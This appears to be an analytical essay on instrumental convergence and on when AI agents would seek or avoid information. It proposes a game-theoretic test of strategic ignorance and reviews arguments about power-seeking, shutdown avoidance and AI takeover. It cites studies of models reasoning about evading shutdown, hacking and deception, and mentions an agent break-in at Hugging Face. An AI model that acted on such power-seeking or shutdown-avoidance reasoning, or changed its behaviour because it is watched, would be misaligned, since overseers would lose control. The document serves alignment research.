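A direct test needs a second player who responds to what the model knows. The earlier game of Chicken would work, with the model as Ann and a simple program as Bob. The model can look at Bob's move before choosing its own, at no charge. In the secret version, Bob never learns whether the model looked, and he swerves half the time. In the visible version, Bob goes straight if the model has looked and otherwise swerves half the time. The researchers tell the model in advance how Bob behaves.

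As with Ann, looking raises the model's average payoff when it is secret and lowers it when it is visible. A model that understands strategic ignorance should therefore look in the secret version and refuse in the visible one. A model that does the same thing in both is following a habit, either of gathering information or of avoiding it. In a further version, Bob could treat the model better for having looked. A model that refused there too would probably be reacting to being watched.

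The researchers should present the game as ordinary work, such as a negotiation with a supplier, so that the model is less likely to recognize it. They should also withhold Bob's move from a model that declines to look, because asking the model to pretend not to know it is a poor substitute. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026), four models played characters choosing between two places to search. Changing a fact the character could not have known shifted the models' choices by 49 to 63 percentage points.

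A later version could replace the program with another AI model, which might reward ignorance more than a person would. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked people and 19 configurations of AI models to judge patients whose behavior had put their health at risk. On every question, nearly all the configurations gave more weight than people did to whether the patient had known about the risk or could easily have found out. If models judge each other this way, an agent dealing with other AI systems could gain more from not knowing a fact than one dealing with people, as long as it could not easily have learned it.

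The experiment should also offer the model harmless facts, such as the state of the road. A model with a strategic reason to avoid seeing Bob's move would still look these up. If it stopped looking them up after a few rounds of being punished for watching Bob, it would have learned a more general reluctance to look than the game justifies.

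## Could many small exceptions add up to general restraint?

Each reason for ignorance described so far covers a limited set of facts. Together, these reasons might cover many facts, or make an agent cautious about learning anything. To find out, we have to add up what the agent would gain and lose over its whole search.

### A thousand facts

Suppose that an agent could learn 1,000 facts, each with a decision value of 1, and that these values add up. Ten of the facts also carry a loss of 20 each if others know the agent has them.

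| What the agent learns | Total value |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Everything | 1,000 − 200 = 800 |
| Everything except the ten harmful facts | 990 |

The agent does best to avoid only the ten harmful facts and learn the other 99 percent. If it can't tell in advance which ten are harmful, each fact has a 1 percent chance of causing a loss of 20. Each is then worth 0.8 on average, so the agent should learn them all. Learning everything remains better than learning nothing until the loss from each harmful fact reaches 100. Above that, the agent does best to learn nothing.

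General restraint therefore requires two conditions.

1. The harmful facts are so costly that together they outweigh everything else the agent could learn.
2. The agent can't recognize them in advance.

Even a rough warning sign can keep the second condition from holding. Suppose the agent can only narrow the harmful facts down to a group of 100. If it avoids the whole group, it still gains 900, however much harm those facts would do. If the group contains only nine of the ten harmful facts, learning the other 900 facts is worthwhile as long as the remaining harmful one does less than 900 in harm.

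The harm may not be proportional to the number of harmful facts the agent knows. People who don't mind an agent knowing one thing about them may worry if it knows ten. Suppose the total harm grows with the square of the number of harmful facts, so that it is 10 for one fact, 40 for two and 1,000 for all ten. If the agent can't tell which facts are harmful, it does best to learn about half of the 1,000 facts, for an expected net gain of about 225. But if people become hostile when the agent learns the first harmful fact, and no more hostile after that, an agent that already knows one has no reason to avoid the rest.

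### Bundles and inferences

An agent usually learns many facts at once, as when it opens a mailbox or a database, so it may have to give up harmless facts to avoid a harmful one. Suppose the 1,000 facts come in bundles of equal size, each with at most one harmful fact, and the agent knows which bundles contain one.

| Facts in each bundle | Bundles with a harmful fact | Best total if each harmful fact costs 20 | Best total if each costs 200 |
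|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 1,000 | 990 | 990 |
| 10 | 10 of 100 | 900 | 900 |
| 50 | 10 of 20 | 800 | 500 |
| 100 | 10 of 10 | 800 | 0 |

If each harmful fact has a value of −20, the agent opens every large bundle, because the other facts inside are worth more than the harm. If each has a value of −200 and the bundles contain 100 facts, it opens none. Bundling can therefore produce general restraint even in an agent that recognizes every danger.

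This happens only if the harmful facts are spread across many bundles. If all ten were in a single bundle of 100, the agent could skip that bundle and still learn the other 900 facts. Facts that one rival could use against the agent will often be in the same bundle, such as that rival's letters. The agent may also be able to split a bundle by having a separate copy of itself read it and pass on only the harmless parts, provided that outsiders trust that the copy won't pass on the rest.

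One discovery can also lead to another. Suppose the agent could work out each harmful fact by combining two particular harmless ones. To stay ignorant, it has to skip one fact from each pair as well as the ten harmful facts, which leaves 980. If 20 separate pairs would each reveal the same harmful fact, it has to skip 200 harmless facts in all, which leaves 790. Skipping that many is slightly worse than learning everything if each harmful fact does 20 units of harm, but much better if each does 200.

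A more capable agent will see more of these connections, so it has to give up more to remain ignorant. Others may realize this and assume it has already worked out the harmful facts. The agent then suffers the harm whether or not it learns them because, as with the earlier conditions for harm, ignorance protects it only if others believe it is ignorant. If each harmful fact lowers its payoff by 200, the agent ends up with −2,000 by learning nothing and −1,000 by learning everything.

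Nobody can count facts and harms this neatly, so how often both conditions hold is a matter of judgment, but it seems to be rare. Schelling's motorist knows where the policeman is standing, and an engineer can recognize a patent before reading it, so each knows what to avoid. Information about other agents' commitments comes closest to meeting both conditions, because losing a commitment race can be very harmful and, as Soto's trade-off implies, an agent can't always foresee which line of thought will reveal a rival's plans. Even then, the agent knows which subject to be careful with.

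A single catastrophic fact could also meet the first condition if it were hidden among thousands of ordinary ones. But an agent that fears such a fact should also consider that another fact might save it from catastrophe. If one of the 1,000 facts were a warning worth an extra 1,000, learning everything would remain worthwhile until the harm from each harmful fact reached 200.

### Limits that have nothing to do with harm

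An agent may leave many more facts unlearned because they are useless to it. Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 facts bear on the agent's goal, and learning any fact takes effort worth 0.1. If the agent can tell which facts are relevant, it will skip the other 900, which is 90 times the maximum that strategic harm could rule out.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow describes an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It has no reason to improve its own mind first, because that would delay the delivery. Gallow also points out that being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he isn't trying to become one, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take to get it.

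This kind of restraint weakens as learning takes less effort. Suppose each of the 900 apparently irrelevant facts has a 1 percent chance of turning out to be worth 1, giving it an expected value of 0.01. The agent ignores the facts if the effort of learning each one is 0.1, but learns them all if it is 0.001.

Gallow would resist the assumption that learning has smaller downsides for a superintelligent agent. He argues that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the downsides will be small is assuming something about its desires. But learning usually takes time, energy and computing power that the agent could have used to get what it wants. If it needs less of these to learn each fact, it gives up less by learning, unless it dislikes the learning itself.

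Modest goals don't always keep a search small either. In the milk example, much of the restraint comes from the hurry. Without a deadline, an agent trying to make the delivery as certain as possible could keep checking for roadworks, power cuts and product recalls long after a person would have left for the store.

### What agents would pursue, and how far

The example of the 1,000 facts assumes that an agent will learn whatever it would benefit from learning. Thorstad questions this step in Bostrom's convergence thesis. He argues that even if something would be useful for many goals, it doesn't follow that many agents would be likely to pursue it. He calls the second claim Goal Pursuit.

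Goal Pursuit is harder to establish because agents have several goals at once. Thorstad has many uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) raises a related difficulty for the argument about self-preservation, which has to specify how agents balance conflicting goals.

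Thorstad adds that Goal Pursuit leaves open how much of something an agent would pursue. Most people, for example, want some money, but very few want to rule the world. The argument that AI will take over needs the stronger claim that agents would be likely to pursue things like power so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Thorstad calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

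Thorstad's distinctions limit how an agent is likely to get information more than which subjects it studies. An agent that also values privacy might read everything in a public library and leave private mail alone. Reading a library book takes nothing from anyone, so an agent's other goals will give it less reason to avoid that than to avoid taking money, and much less than to avoid breaking into a computer. We can therefore accept that knowledge is useful for almost any goal without predicting that agents will get it by force or deception.

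The break-in at Hugging Face shows that real systems don't always hold back, though the agents involved all shared one goal.

Thorstad also argues that language models understand competing values well enough to avoid crude mistakes. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up its research. It answered no and gave moral reasons. A chatbot's answer about an imaginary plan is weak evidence of what an agent would do during a real task, when it might not consider the question.

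Thorstad's other main criticism concerns arguments that count an agent's options. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, agents do best to keep more options open, and so to avoid being shut down. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that agents would tend to enter it. But a sophisticated agent would presumably realize that all the states in Dreamland are much alike. If so, we can infer little about what the agent will choose from the number of states, either in Dreamland or in the original problem.

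Counting policies would exaggerate the appeal of information in the same way. An agent with two possible acts and a report that could come out in ten ways has 1,024 policies, even if the report is about the weather on Neptune. Tarsney avoids this by comparing the lotteries over outcomes that are available to the agent. If the weather on Neptune has no bearing on those outcomes, responding to the report gives the agent no lottery that it couldn't get by tossing coins.

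### Gallow's biases

Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent, which he calls Sia, if we knew nothing about her desires. He represents those desires by giving each "world", or complete way things could go, a random value that is independent of the others. He proves that, for any two courses of action, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one to the other.

Some biases still appear when Sia has three or more options or makes several choices in a row. She is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to keep her present desires in many situations, and to make choices that give her more choices later. Gallow finds no similar bias toward resources, technology or improving her own mind. Improving her mind might even leave more to chance, because Sia wouldn't know what she would choose afterward.

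These biases can be very small. Discussing a draft of his paper *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow explains that he counts any probability above 1/N as a bias, where N is the number of options. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but unlikely to pick either. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which cites the convergence thesis as supporting evidence, concedes that the size of such effects is an open question.

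We can calculate how likely Sia is to seek information in a simple case. Suppose she is in one of two equally likely situations and can find out which before she acts. Gallow allows her to care about anything, including whether she has looked, so the same act counts as a different world depending on whether she looked first, and each world has its own random value. If those values follow the same bell curve, the chance that Sia looks is as follows.

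| | Two possible acts | Ten possible acts |
|---|---|---|
| Sia may care whether she has looked | About 58% | About 78% |
| Sia doesn't care whether she has looked | 75% | 95% |

In the bottom row, Sia gains by looking unless the same act is best in both situations, which happens half the time with two acts. In that case she tosses a coin. The top row is lower because some agents happen to dislike the worlds in which they have looked. With two acts, 42 percent of them would refuse free information for that reason alone.

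One commenter on Gallow's draft objected that similar worlds should have similar values. An agent that wants diamonds will probably care much more about getting them than about how it learned where they were. If the value of a world barely depends on whether the agent has looked, the results move toward the bottom row.

Another commenter, Jeremy Gillen, argued that Gallow was comparing the wrong things. He imagined an agent choosing between a million small changes to the world and a plan that first improves its technology and then makes 999,999 larger changes. Gallow's theorem implies that a random agent is equally likely to prefer either plan. But Gillen wanted to know how often the best of all possible plans begins by improving technology, and he expected that it almost always could.

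The example with two acts supports Gillen's point. Any single plan that includes looking has an even chance of beating any single plan that doesn't, but the best plan begins with looking 58 percent of the time because more plans begin that way. Gallow had replied to the first version of Gillen's objection by saying that plans for gaining power are more numerous but also less predictable, and that he had no idea which effect would be stronger. In this example, plans with and without looking leave the same amount to chance, so only their number matters.

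Tarsney replies differently about power, arguing that a 50 percent chance of the first superintelligent AI seeking it would be more than enough to worry about. A bias toward gathering information could likewise matter to developers even if many agents lacked it, but it would not justify confidence about any particular agent.

A system's training should be better evidence about its goals than a random draw. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested a small reasoning model at 16 points in its training, using 76 tasks about behavior such as evading shutdown, hacking and deception. The share of answers that showed such reasoning rose from 25 percent at the start to 46 percent, then fell to 12 percent by the end. The tasks did not measure how much information the model would seek, and the two AI judges agreed on only 69 percent of answers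 on average. Still, if training can change related behavior this much in both directions, it could plausibly strengthen or weaken a tendency to search for information.

### Tarsney's limits on prediction

Tarsney's Propositions 1 and 2 favor free information, but he acknowledges that information is almost never literally free. An agent that spends an afternoon reading a report gives up whatever else it could have done in that time. Reading and not reading then each close off something that the other leaves open, so we can no longer use Propositions 1 and 2 to say which an agent is likely to choose.

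Even a better measure of power might not rank such choices reliably. Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that no measure can rank every pair of situations and still reliably predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. His proof compares the power to prevent any one outcome with the power to make any one outcome more likely.

To apply this to information, suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent has time to read either a safety survey or an instruction manual. The survey would let it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The manual would let it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. The table shows each agent's chance of getting an outcome it is happy with.

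| | Reads the survey | Reads the manual |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that is happy with any outcome except one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Agent that is happy with only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please chooses the survey, and one that is hard to please chooses the manual. If we don't know which kind is more common, we can predict that an agent of either kind will want to read something, but not which source it will read.

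Tarsney's argument also fails when others respond to what the agent knows. In Chicken, for example, once Ann looks, she can no longer get the average payoff she had in ignorance. In such cases, Propositions 1 and 2 don't imply that she will refuse to look. We need to know her payoffs to predict that.

The convergence thesis predicts more about what agents will do when they have a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, so no other position could give an agent higher expected utility, whatever it wants. The ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is almost as good. Many different agents might therefore take large risks or make large sacrifices to get it, unless they already have good prospects or the sacrifices are very large. The thesis predicts less in a world with many powerful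 agents, like today's, because nobody can expect that much power and seeking more may mean giving up a quiet private life.

An agent with a real chance of near-absolute power would have reason to learn whatever could help it succeed, including its rivals' strengths and weaknesses. Some of the strongest reasons to stay ignorant also concern those rivals, because they could still threaten the agent. It might put off learning what they had committed to, but it could hardly defeat them without knowing anything about them.

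If an agent ever gained absolute power in Tarsney's sense, it would gain nothing from further information, because it could already bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with near-absolute power would probably keep searching. To keep an outcome nearly certain, it would have to notice when something was going wrong, so it would need to keep watching the rest of the world.
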